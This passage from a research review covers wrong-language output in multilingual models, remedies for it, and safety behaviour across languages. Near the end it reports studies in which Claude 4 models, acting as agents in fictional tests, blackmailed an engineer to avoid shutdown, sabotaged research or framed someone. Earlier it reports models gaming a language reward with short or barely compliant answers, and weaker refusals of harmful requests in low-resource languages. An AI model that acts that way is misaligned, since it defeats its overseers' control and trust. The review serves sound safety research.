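where δ is the average error gradient on the new facts. The old facts therefore all move together. If the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, the errors agree and push every answer towards that half. Old facts with answers in the other half become unreachable, but the differences between them survive. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, the pushes mostly cancel and there is only slow forgetting. The slow kind comes from changes to individual facts, and continued training doesn't undo it.

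English-only fine-tuning resembles the concentrated case in Palit and colleagues' study, since all the answers come from one part of the vocabulary, though the study wasn't about language. By analogy, English-only fine-tuning would push every answer towards English while leaving the model's Korean mostly intact, and adding other languages would cancel much of that push. Both predictions match the mT5 experiments, in which a second fine-tuning language removed most of the accidental German.

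The spontaneous recovery seems less likely to carry over to title generation. Palit and colleagues saw it in a pretrained language model only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, whereas a text gives many clues to its title. Li and Murray's model still wrote German titles after ten passes through the data.

The thin-change account is about abilities, and a model can keep an ability while losing the tendency to use it. The base version of Llama 2 kept to the language of the prompt, so if the chat version has a wrapper, it is the tendency to answer in English. Removing that wrapper would improve the output, as the neuron edits did in Llama 3 8B.

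### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim that pretraining outweighs later training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that models are elastic, like springs, and tend to return towards their pretraining behaviour when further training disturbs them.

Their theorem treats training as data compression, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. It involves three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for fine-tuning (D₂) and a very small one for the later disturbance (D₃). Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two. Then

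dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a small disturbance changes the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The datasets are independent, and k is very large while l is very small.
- The probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset.
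- The model compresses all three datasets together.

Ji and colleagues name the Pareto distribution as the main theoretical limitation, but the joint compression is probably a bigger problem for applying the result, because real training is sequential. The last dataset can have far more influence than expected from its size, depending on the learning rate and the number of passes, which the theorem leaves out.

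The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. It treats a lower normalised compression rate as better and interprets the rise in both rates as deterioration. But it defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rise would mean better compression. The theorem therefore supports the relative size of the two changes more firmly than their direction.

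Ji and colleagues tested for resistance in experiments that don't depend on the theorem. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on the outputs of another. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large (0.159 against 0.202), but others were negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions use different texts, so part of the gap may arise only because the earlier version's outputs are easier to predict.

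To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews were more positive at first, but they lost that positivity faster and ended up less positive than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But the second stage trained the models to write negative reviews, so the drop doesn't by itself show a return to pretrained behaviour. The drop was fast at first and then slowed, which is more suggestive of a return, because any pull towards pretrained behaviour should be strongest when a model is furthest from it.

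*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It argues that the examples furthest from the model's current predictions cause most of the reversion.

### A reply to elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for the rebound. In their theory, each training step changes a behaviour through a driving force from the new data and a rebound force that depends on the model's current output. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

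−p × Σ a(i)² + (1 − p) × Σ b(i)²

where p is the probability of the trained behaviour, and a(i) and b(i) are the probabilities of token i when the model does and doesn't show it. The sum of squares is large when the model always uses the same few words. If p is 0.9 and the trained behaviour always starts with one of two equally likely words, the first term is −0.45. With ten equally likely words, it is −0.09. A narrowly trained behaviour should therefore be easier to dislodge.

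In experiments with training sets at four levels of variety, models that had learned a behaviour from a fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned it from varied examples, even when the later training data was unrelated. The rebound towards earlier behaviour also worked in both directions, so models trained into a bad behaviour lost it quickly when trained further on ordinary data.

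Another experiment is harder to explain as a pull towards pretraining. Huang and colleagues trained models to write positive text, reversed the training until their scores matched the original model's, and then trained them on positive text again. Models that had trained for longer in the first round relearned faster. All the models began the last round with about the same score, so the fine-tuning must have left a trace that the score didn't reflect. The researchers describe their results only as consistent with the theory, because they couldn't measure the forces in models of this size.

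None of these experiments tested the choice of language. Applied to language, elasticity predicts that a little unrelated training would make Llama 2's chat model answer in Korean again, because its base model kept to Korean and was trained on far more data than was used for fine-tuning. The released chat model's wrong-language output rules out the looser claim that the larger dataset always determines a model's behavior, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't predict that the model would return to Korean without further training.

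### What decides the outcome

The amount of data matters less than elasticity might suggest. Fine-tuning can override pretraining on thousands of times more data if it moves the model far enough. The learning-rate experiments on mT5 showed this for language, and Shenfeld and colleagues' divergence measure suggests why fine-tuning on the same dataset can do little damage in one run and a lot in another.

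Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that appears in the model's sampled answers. A reward for Swahili reasoning has no effect if none of those answers contain any, even though the model gives such reasoning a probability above zero. For this reason, Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial answers used it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because developers supply the training text.

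A new behavior seems to carry over to more languages when the fine-tuning data is more linguistically varied. Dobler and colleagues trained models to reason in the prompt's language, some with prompts in one language and others with prompts in 11. Both groups learned to do this in the languages they were trained on. In other languages, the models trained on 11 consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, while those trained on one did so in only 35.0% of their answers.

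Training only on Thai is consistent with both "reason in the prompt's language" and "reason in Thai", the same ambiguity that led the translation models to ignore their tags. The models wrongly reasoned in their one training language in 51.0% of these answers and in English in 9.0%, so on unfamiliar prompts the most recent training had far more influence than English did.

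## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Several remedies nearly eliminate wrong-language output in their developers' own tests. Naming the language in the prompt takes almost no effort, but it fails with some models and on hard problems. Further training can be more dependable, though it often lowers accuracy on other tasks. Filters that act while the model writes mostly avoid this loss of accuracy, but they block some foreign words that belong in the text.

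The earlier experiments on Command R and mT5 suggest that developers can prevent much of the wrong-language output by including several languages in the fine-tuning data and keeping the learning rate low. The remedies below are for models that already have the problem.

### Temperature and beam search

Some wrong-language tokens are improbable ones picked by chance, so the simplest remedy is to lower the temperature. Marchisio and colleagues tried this on Command R with prompts in six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The table gives the word-level pass rate (%) for all six languages and for three of them.

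| Temperature | Six languages | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| 1.0 | 86.5 | 95.9 | 74.5 | 74.7 |

Most of the damage occurs at temperatures above 0.7, and most of it is in Japanese and Chinese. (The paper's text gives the last average as 83.5%, but the six figures in its table average 86.5%.) Restricting sampling to fewer tokens made little difference at the default temperature of 0.3.

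These settings did much less for whole lines in the wrong language. When an English prompt asked for another language, Command R's line-level pass rate stayed between 64.0% and 68.2% whatever the sampling settings. A likely reason is that the model often ranks an English word first in this situation, and reducing randomness can't correct that.

Beam search, keeping ten partial responses instead of one, raised the word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0% when the answer should be in the language of the prompt. But it lowered the line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4% when an English prompt asked for another language. This matches the earlier result for zero-shot translation.

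Marchisio and colleagues conclude that beam search beats sampling overall, but their figures don't allow a clean comparison. Beam search with a beam of one and sampling at a temperature of zero both always choose the most likely token. Yet with these settings, beam search scored 74.1% on the cross-lingual prompts and sampling scored no more than 68.2%, so something else must have differed between the experiments.

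### Naming the language and giving examples

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* measured how much it helps to name the output language in the prompt, using Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise up to 1,000 texts in each of eight languages. When the prompt was written in the target language but didn't name it, 98.5% of the Hindi summaries and 99.6% of the Korean ones were in the wrong language. Naming the language reduced this to 0.4% for Hindi and 27.3% for Korean. The summaries also matched the human-written ones far better, mainly because they were now in the same language.

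A general warning in the prompt helps much less. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba gave Qwen3-8B a prompt that explained language confusion and showed a Korean sentence containing a stray English word, along with the corrected version. The share of translations with unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

Worked examples can help or hurt. Five of them nearly eliminated wrong-language output in the Command R base model, as described earlier. But for prompts that should be answered in their own language, adding one example conversation to the fine-tuned Command R cut its line-level pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. The example was in a different language from the prompt, which may have misled the model. For English prompts that asked for an answer in another language, adding an example raised the rate from 68.1% to 82.9%. Sterz and colleagues also found mixed results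 on cross-lingual prompts of this kind. Five examples raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 91.0% to 94.3%, left Qwen 2.5 7B at 92.3% and lowered Gemma 2 2B from 81.8% to 76.1%.

Reasoning models can also stop following an explicit language instruction when problems get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models maths problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in one of eight languages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of the easiest Bengali problems, but on only 1.6% at the next level. In Swahili, the share fell from 89.9% to 1.9%.

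At the same time, accuracy in Swahili rose from 4.5% to 35.7%, although the problems were harder. The model probably could have solved many more of the easy problems if it had ignored the instruction on those too. The effect varies between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any level, but for each of the eight languages, it gave at least 90% of its final answers in the requested language, even on the hardest problems.

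### Adding a penalty for the wrong language

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't single out wrong-language tokens. Its penalty is −log p(c), where c is the correct next token. For any other token j, the slope of this penalty with respect to the token's score u(j) is

∂(−log p(c)) / ∂u(j) = p(j)

Each training step therefore lowers the score of every token except the correct one, in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the correct German word is "Zuerst", and the model gives a probability of 0.2 each to "First" and to "Dann" (then), which would also be a reasonable start. Training lowers both scores equally, although only "First" is in the wrong language.

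Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, argue that this missing penalty is a cause of the fault. They tracked a small model, SmolLM2, during pretraining and found that it became better at predicting both Korean responses and versions of them with other languages mixed in. That alone is weak evidence, because a model learning several languages should get better at both, so how much better it predicts one than the other matters more.

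Their remedy is ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), an existing form of preference tuning. Each training example pairs a Korean prompt with a Korean response to prefer and an English one to reject. Let P be the typical probability per token of a response (the geometric mean), and let its odds be P / (1 − P). The loss is then

loss = supervised penalty − λ log [odds(preferred) / (odds(preferred) + odds(rejected))]

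where λ sets the weight of the second term, here 0.1. The loss now falls when the English response becomes less likely, even if the Korean one becomes no more likely.

Lee and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 10,000 such examples. The share of its sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 30.4% to 98.8% at a temperature of 1.2, and from 93.8% to 99.9% at 0.7. Accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice test didn't fall noticeably.

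But supervised fine-tuning on the Korean responses alone did nearly as well, so much of the improvement may come from the Korean data rather than the penalty. ORPO had a clearer effect on the model's probabilities, producing the largest gap in loss between Korean and mixed responses of any method tested. The study covers only Korean, and other researchers found a larger drop in performance. When Zhang and colleagues used ORPO on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a multilingual exam fell from 61.4% to 57.3%.

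### Training on a single token

A Korean answer with one Ukrainian word in it is mostly correct, but ORPO lowers the probability of the whole response. *TLPO*, from researchers at Samsung SDS, trains the model only at the confusion point:

1. The model writes a response, and a program finds the first token in the wrong language. If there isn't one, training skips the response.
2. The software takes the 16 likeliest tokens at that position. It lets the model continue each one for three more tokens, enough to complete a character, and checks the language.
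3. Training makes the right-language tokens likelier and the others less likely.

The size of the push on each token i is

A(i) = p(i) × (R(i) − μ) / Z

where R is the reward (higher for the right language), μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the pushes so that their sizes add up to 1. Suppose there are only three candidates, a wrong-language token with a probability of 0.5 and two right-language ones with 0.3 and 0.2. The pushes are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The likelier right-language token gets the larger push, so the model should keep preferring it.

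The researchers compared four methods on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from the same kind of pairs as ORPO but omits the supervised penalty. The table gives the percentage of responses with no wrong-language word and the average accuracy on ten other tests, some of them in English.

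| Method | Right language, English words allowed | Accuracy | Right language, English words count as errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English words were allowed, TLPO improved the models' use of the right language as much as supervised fine-tuning did, with almost no loss of accuracy on average. Supervised fine-tuning probably reduces accuracy less than this result suggests, because the supervised models learned to imitate answers from a public collection, which may have been worse than their own. DPO and ORPO used responses that the models had written themselves.

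Banning English entirely was harder and had worse side effects. The researchers suggest that English words often help the models stay precise, so suppressing them also damages the content.

Some individual losses were also larger than the averages. For Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic, with English words allowed, TLPO raised the share of responses in the right language from 93.5% to 99.5%, but the model's accuracy on English maths problems with Arabic instructions fell from 74.9% to 65.2%. DPO lowered that accuracy only to 73.0%.

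TLPO's training prompts were all in the target language, but the models also improved on English prompts that asked for a reply in that language, from 93.7% to 97.7%. In a separate test with eight candidate tokens, three of them in the wrong language, the update also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens that weren't among the eight. The researchers think the update weakens components that all tokens of a language share. They didn't report whether training for one language helps with another.

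Rewards for whole responses can have unintended effects. The same team tried GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a response in the right language and −1 for one with an error. Three of the four models began to write shorter responses, which have fewer chances for a mistake. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports another problem, with a method that combines a language detector's result with a score from a stronger judge model. The trained model often produced reasoning full of Chinese and English words, apparently with just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

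### Changing the scores as the model writes

A program can also correct the choice of token without retraining the model. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* adds a constant α to the scores of numbers, punctuation and all tokens in the target language's script. This multiplies the odds of any boosted token against any unboosted one by e^α, which is about 20 for α = 3. Because α is the same for all boosted tokens, their probabilities relative to one another don't change.

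With this method, Llama 3 8B wrote at most 0.2% of its summaries in the wrong language for seven of the eight languages. For Korean, it still wrote 10.4% in the wrong language, compared with 27.3% when the prompt only named the language. Summary quality rose slightly in most languages, and the model ran as fast as before.

An adaptive version boosts the target language only when the most likely token in that language and the most likely token outside it have similar probabilities. This lets the model write an English acronym in a Japanese sentence when it gives the acronym a much higher probability than any Japanese token, but it would also let through a wrong English word with a similarly high probability. The adaptive version reduced speed from 1,146 to 838 tokens per second.

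Boosting requires someone to specify the target language in advance, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate uses the model's activations to infer which languages are allowed.

The gate is based on an analysis of Qwen3-8B's confusion points, the positions where the software could draw a token in a different language. The wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, but a right-language token was among the top three at 99.29%. These percentages are consistent with 80 and 140 cases out of 141, so the sample may have been small.

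The first figure is why lowering the temperature barely helps this model. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.6, sampling avoids it four times in ten, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, never does. Greedy decoding prevents an error only when the wrong token isn't the most likely one. In the translation test, it lowered the rate of Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Command R improved much more at low temperatures, so its stray words were apparently more often unlikely tokens picked by chance.

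The second figure means that the software can usually block the wrong language and still have a plausible token to choose. At these points, the model can still continue in the right language but ranks that continuation too low. A token in the right language may still be a poor choice, so the gate also needs a test of translation quality.

### How the gate works

The gate is a small network that reads the model's last activation at each step. It predicts which of four families the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or all other scripts. The software then removes any candidate token from a forbidden family.

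Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on the model's own predictions, after correcting them for a bias. A token's score is the product of three quantities:

u(i) = |h| × |e(i)| × cos(h, e(i))

Here h is the activation and e(i) is the token's output vector, a list of numbers that the model stores for it. A token can score highly because its vector points the same way as h or because the vector is long. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from the smaller scripts. The researchers divided each score by the vector's length, then trained the gate to allow the families that still appeared among the top candidates.

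Zhang and colleagues note that vector length can't be the whole cause, because Chinese and English tokens both have long vectors and models still confuse them. But the correction made the gate work better. The table shows the percentage of translations that contain characters from the wrong script.

| Model and error | No gate | Gate without the correction | Gate with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
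| Qwen3-8B, Chinese or Japanese | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Latin | 12.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese or Japanese | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Latin | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Translation quality stayed the same for Qwen3-8B and rose slightly for Llama. The gate's training data covered more than 200 languages and included material from the translation collection used in this test. But the gate also removed most of the unwanted Chinese from answers to exam questions and programming tasks, which came from other collections. The share of programming tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in ten tries fell from 86.7% to 84.4%.

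The gate's main side effect is that it also reduces legitimate language mixing. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9% on sentences whose human translation contains some, below the 38.4% in a set of human translations. The gate allowed 86.7% of the English words in the model's output that people had judged natural.

The gate works by script, so it can't distinguish Spanish from English. It also always allows the script of the previous word, to avoid cutting off a foreign phrase halfway. If a model has started answering in English when it should be using Korean, the gate will let it continue in English.

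### Steering the activations

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards a language. Yunfan and colleagues proposed an early version, LSI (language steering at inference), in 2025. It uses a classifier to find the positions in an activation that best identify the language, then changes only those positions.

Sterz and colleagues built ReCoVeR partly because LSI lowered accuracy. They ran the same sentences through a model in many languages and averaged the activations in each layer, which gave a vector v for each language. Subtracting the average c over all languages removes most of what the sentences have in common, such as their subject matter:

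r(language) = v(language) − c

To get a German answer to a French prompt, the software adds a multiple of the direction r(German) − r(French) in every layer. This pushes the model towards German and away from French. A trained version, ReCoVeR+, also learns a small correction from 4,400 prompts and responses.

The gain was largest when the question was in one non-English language and the answer was requested in another. The table gives averages over eight requested languages. Accuracy counts only correct answers in the requested language.

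| Model | Measure | No steering | LSI | ReCoVeR | ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Line-level pass rate | 33.1 | 33.4 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| | Accuracy | 16.6 | 13.8 | 25.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Line-level pass rate | 58.0 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| | Accuracy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Line-level pass rate | 35.7 | 41.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| | Accuracy | 17.9 | 14.3 | 27.4 | 29.4 |

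Without steering, these models tended to answer in the language of the question rather than defaulting to English. When a question in another language asked for an English answer, Llama's pass rate was 11.9%. LSI mainly pushes a model away from English, which would explain why it helped so little here.

Steering had less to correct when the answer should be in the language of the question, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with ReCoVeR and to 52.8% with LSI. ReCoVeR raised Qwen's accuracy slightly and hardly changed Gemma's.

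ReCoVeR+ also worked in languages that its training examples left out. On English prompts that asked for Korean, it raised Gemma's pass rate from 77.0% to 99.3%, and the rates for Italian, Turkish and Vietnamese rose to about 98%. However, the answers in these languages were sometimes less accurate than with the simpler version. When the questions weren't in English, Gemma's accuracy in Turkish was 24.5% with ReCoVeR+, compared with 35.6% with the simpler version.

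The desired language must be specified for steering to work, so steering can't help with mixed prompts where choosing the language is the difficult part. Computing the vectors also requires translations of the same sentences. *LangFIR* (2026) avoids the need for translations by building its vectors from text in one language at a time.

### Which remedies change what the model has learned?

Some remedies change the model's weights. These include three described earlier: training only the last layers, penalising a language's features during fine-tuning, and splitting the vocabulary. Others change only the model's input, its activations or its choice of token.

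| Remedy | Changes the weights? | Example of its effect | Main cost | New languages or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0 instead of 1 | No | Command R, responses without stray words: 86.5% to 97.2% | Less varied text | Little effect on cross-lingual prompts |
| Naming the language | No | Llama 3 8B, wrong-language Hindi summaries: 98.5% to 0.4% | Can lower accuracy when models reason in the language | Often fails on harder maths |
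| Token boosting | No | Llama 3 8B, wrong-language Korean summaries: 27.3% to 10.4% | Needs the target language; weak within one script | Eight languages, one task |
| Language Confusion Gate | No | Qwen3-8B, Latin letters: 12.1% to 2.0% | Blocks some legitimate English | Worked on new tasks |
| ReCoVeR | No | Llama 3.1 8B, line-level pass rate: 33.1% to 93.7% | Needs the target language; small accuracy losses | Trained version worked in new languages |
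| ORPO | Yes | OLMo 2 7B, Korean sentences: 30.4% to 98.8% | Lower accuracy in two of three studies | Korean only in the main study |
| TLPO | Yes | Four models, right-language responses: 96.7% to 99.2% | Small on average, large in some cases | New prompts; each version tested in its own language |

Remedies that leave the weights unchanged only block wrong-language output or steer the model away from it, so the original error rate returns when they are switched off. ORPO and TLPO, which change the weights, are harder to classify. They might reduce the model's tendency to choose the wrong language, or they might add a late correction that works like a filter, suppressing wrong-language output on familiar prompts.

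One way to tell whether training has changed the tendency itself is to look at probabilities instead of outputs. If it has, the wrong language should be unlikely at a temperature of 1, on unfamiliar prompts and in languages that weren't part of the training. Lee and colleagues' results at high temperatures and the lower probabilities of untrained tokens in *TLPO* suggest such a change, but both come from prompts similar to the training data.

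Researchers could also look for the correction inside the model. If removing a few neurons or undoing the change in the last layers brought the wrong language back, the model would still have the tendency to use it. If the wrong language didn't return, the result would be less informative, because this test could easily miss a correction spread over many layers.

A third option is a relearning test like the one Jain and colleagues ran on story-writing models. Researchers could train the repaired model, and a similar one that never had the fault, on a few wrong-language answers. If the repaired model began answering in the wrong language after much less training, some of the old tendency had probably remained. The comparison model is essential because any model that writes good English can quickly learn to answer in it. Neither the ORPO study nor *TLPO* reports a relearning test.

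## Do safety behaviours fail in the same way?

Developers use the same kinds of fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to answer in the right language, so the two behaviours might fail in the same way. A model could refuse reliably in short English chats, where its developers trained and tested it, but comply with a similar request in Yoruba or partway through a long task with software tools.

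Each explanation for wrong-language output has a counterpart in safety. A model may revert to what it learned in pretraining, fine-tuning may teach it a bad habit, or some of the training examples may be faulty. There is evidence for all three, but most of it comes from fine-tuned models without the comparison to a base model that was informative for Llama and Command R.

### Refusals in less-used languages

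Most safety training is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Prompting models in other languages is therefore a convenient way to test how far refusals carry over.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small chat models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% each, such as English, Polish and Japanese, counted as high-resource. Six with less than 0.1% each (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) counted as low-resource. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

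| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The average was 78.9% in the languages between these groups, such as Arabic, Korean and Hindi, so most of the drop occurs in languages with very little text online. The models refused 9.8% of the harmless requests in the low-resource languages, which means they still distinguished between the two kinds of request to some extent.

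Other studies also find that safeguards are weaker outside English, but the size of the gap varies. *LSR* (2026) reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which human annotators made the final judgments, found safeguards only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the difference depending on the type of harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no bad intent.

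### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues looked inside the models to tell these apart. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in the high-resource languages, and took the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction" v:

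v = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) / ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

The harmfulness score of a new prompt is then h · v, where h is the prompt's activation. The score's ability to separate the two kinds of prompt was measured as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random. It was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused.

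But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall. As an invented example, suppose a model tends to refuse when the score is above 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1, while in Yoruba they score about 4 and −1. The score separates harmful from harmless prompts in both languages, but the model tends to refuse harmful prompts only in English.

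Aziz and colleagues restored many of the missing refusals by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount. They then built a small classifier to decide when to add it, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to set the threshold. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 points to 54.5. Some prompts still got an answer even then, so a misplaced threshold explains only part of the problem.

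This resembles the language failures in which a model could write Korean but didn't, though it isn't clearly a return to pretraining. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so a helpful answer to a harmful Yoruba question is also a product of fine-tuning. Instruction-following may have carried over to Yoruba more than refusal did. That would be a bias from fine-tuning, but all three models had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment can't show when the tendency arose.

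Weak comprehension makes all these figures harder to interpret. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused none of its Yoruba prompts, and warns that low measured harm in Yoruba often means the model didn't understand the request. A test that counts harmful answers scores a confused, irrelevant reply as safe, while a test that counts refusals scores it as a failure. The 43.9% from Aziz and colleagues could therefore overstate the danger, because the models may have given useless answers to some of the requests they didn't refuse. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, so poor grammar can't affect the result. The gap between languages isn't inevitable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the African study,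 understood English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba well and produced little harmful content in any of them.

### Training refusals in one language

The Command R experiment, in which 10% of non-English data made a large difference, has a rough equivalent for refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests and retrained them with DPO, the preference method described earlier. In each training pair, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over six larger languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six smaller ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

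| Languages in training | Pairs | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough. The 70B results support this, since the model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones after English-only training. For the 8B model, however, English-only training worked better in the smaller languages than training on all twelve languages. The paper describes the twelve-language version as the safest for both sizes, but in its table the 8B model did better overall both when trained without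 the English data and when trained on English alone.

The twelve-language set also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so some of the improvement in the 70B model may come from the extra pairs rather than the extra languages. The table shows more clearly that refusals carried over between languages. Retraining on English data alone removed most of the harmful answers in languages that were not in the retraining data, although all of these languages have far more text online than Yoruba.

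### Claude's values in 20 languages

Refusals are only one safety behaviour, and an unusually easy one to count. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looked for subtler differences in 309,815 real conversations involving subjective tasks, such as advice on whether to take a job. The conversations were spread about equally over three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as honesty or warmth, each reply expressed. The researchers reduced these labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

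Claude expressed the most caution in English and the most deference to the user in Arabic. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good the plan is.

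The deference-to-caution scale, which matters most for safety, was one of the two that varied least between languages. The method is also fairly coarse. As The Decoder pointed out, the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation, and the model that assigned the labels belongs to the family under study, so language bias in the labelling could produce some of the differences.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that the kinds of text available differ, with more professional writing in some languages than in others. Some of the variation may not be a fault, because norms of politeness differ between languages. The correct output language is usually clear, but there is no settled standard for how warm Claude should be in Hindi.

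### Training on cases like the test

The best evidence that a pretraining prior can return in safety behaviours comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examines why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios where the model acts as an agent with access to things like a company's email. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

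The researchers considered three causes: safety training that rewarded the wrong thing, side effects of the rest of the training, and gaps in the safety training that let the model revert to its pretraining prior. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so the agent scenarios were unfamiliar. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with a scheming AI, as in science fiction.

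Their attempts to repair Claude Sonnet 4 show how much the choice of data matters. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three scenarios.

| Extra training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
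| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

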